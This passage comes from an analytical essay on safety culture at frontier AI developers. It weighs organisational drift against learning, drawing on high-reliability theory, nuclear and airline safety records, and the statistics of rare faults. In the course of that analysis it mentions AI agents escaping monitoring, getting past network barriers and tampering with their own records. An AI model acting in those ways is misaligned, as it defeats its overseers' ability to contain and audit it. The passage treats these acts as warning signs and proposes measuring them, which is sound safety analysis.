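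They propose a partial test. If companies are learning, changes to their safety rules should follow new information about safety. If deviance is becoming normal, the changes should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses about rivals should become entrenched. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping its pause commitment, and both it and OpenAI have adopted clauses about rivals. But OpenAI extended its monitoring and reversed the burden of proof for severe alerts after its own agents had escaped, which looks like learning. Timing alone will rarely show which is happening, because rivals release models so often that almost any change comes soon after a competitive event.

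Researchers who study high-reliability organisations would say that drift is avoidable. *High reliability organizations* summarises five maxims from Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe: notice weak signals of trouble, resist simple explanations, stay close to daily operations, be able to recover, and defer to expertise. An outsider could use these to judge a company before anything serious went wrong, without waiting centuries for statistics. OpenAI would do well on recovery, since it can roll back a model in a day. It would have done badly on weak signals in the summer of 2026, and on expertise in April 2025, when it gave too little weight to its expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o. But these judgements are easier in hindsight, because managers also receive many weak signals that mean nothing.

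This school's evidence has the same weakness as the optimistic argument about AI. Karlene Roberts, one of its researchers, defined a high-reliability organisation as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organisation passes this test, because one can imagine it failing every second of the day. They would compare accident rates instead, and note that aircraft carrier landings, a favourite example of the school, have a relatively high rate.

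The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal, which has never had an accidental nuclear explosion. He found that the organisations involved often failed to learn from lesser accidents and near misses, partly because group interests and production pressure took priority over safety. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow reports that Sagan found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Perrow had an interest in that verdict, but the case shows that decades without a catastrophe can hide a lot of bad practice.

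### Few visible errors, rare large ones

An industry can be good at removing frequent errors and still be prone to rare, large ones. Quick repair tends to produce this pattern. As Littlewood and Strigini explain, engineers first find and fix the faults that cause errors most often, so the faults that remain cause errors less and less often. In some large computer systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

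Wide use exposes many rare faults, but only those that ordinary use can trigger. It may miss faults that only a skilled attacker or an unusual combination of tools would trigger.

The visible record can be misleading. Suppose common faults cause 1,000 incidents a year, each doing $10,000 of damage, and a rare fault has a 1 per cent chance each year of doing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year from the common faults and $100 million from the rare one. If the company prevents 99 per cent of the common incidents, users will see 10 a year instead of 1,000, but total expected damage will fall by only 9 per cent.

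The Bell telephone network had a similar problem. Its switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year until 15 January 1990, when the network had a large outage. A recent software update had put the same fault in switches across the network, so a switch recovering from a failure could knock out others.

Airlines have reduced both kinds of error, partly because they study small events that resemble the beginnings of a crash. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason argues that, without bad outcomes, collecting such data may be the only way for an organisation to stay wary. British Airways collected pilots' reports and also scanned every flight's recorder, so it did not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Between 1990 and 1995 the rate of reports more than tripled, which on its own would have suggested that the airline was becoming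 more dangerous. But the number of reports that the airline classed as severe or high risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995.

Some of frontier AI's small faults resemble the start of a catastrophe more than others. ChatGPT's flattery and the Thai characters in Claude's answers are weak evidence of whether a model would help someone make a weapon. An agent that gets past a network barrier or tampers with its own records is much closer to the start of a serious accident. A developer could publish how many hours its agents ran, how often they made such attempts and how serious each attempt was. If serious attempts per hour fell as models grew more capable, that would be better evidence of safety than several more years without a catastrophe.
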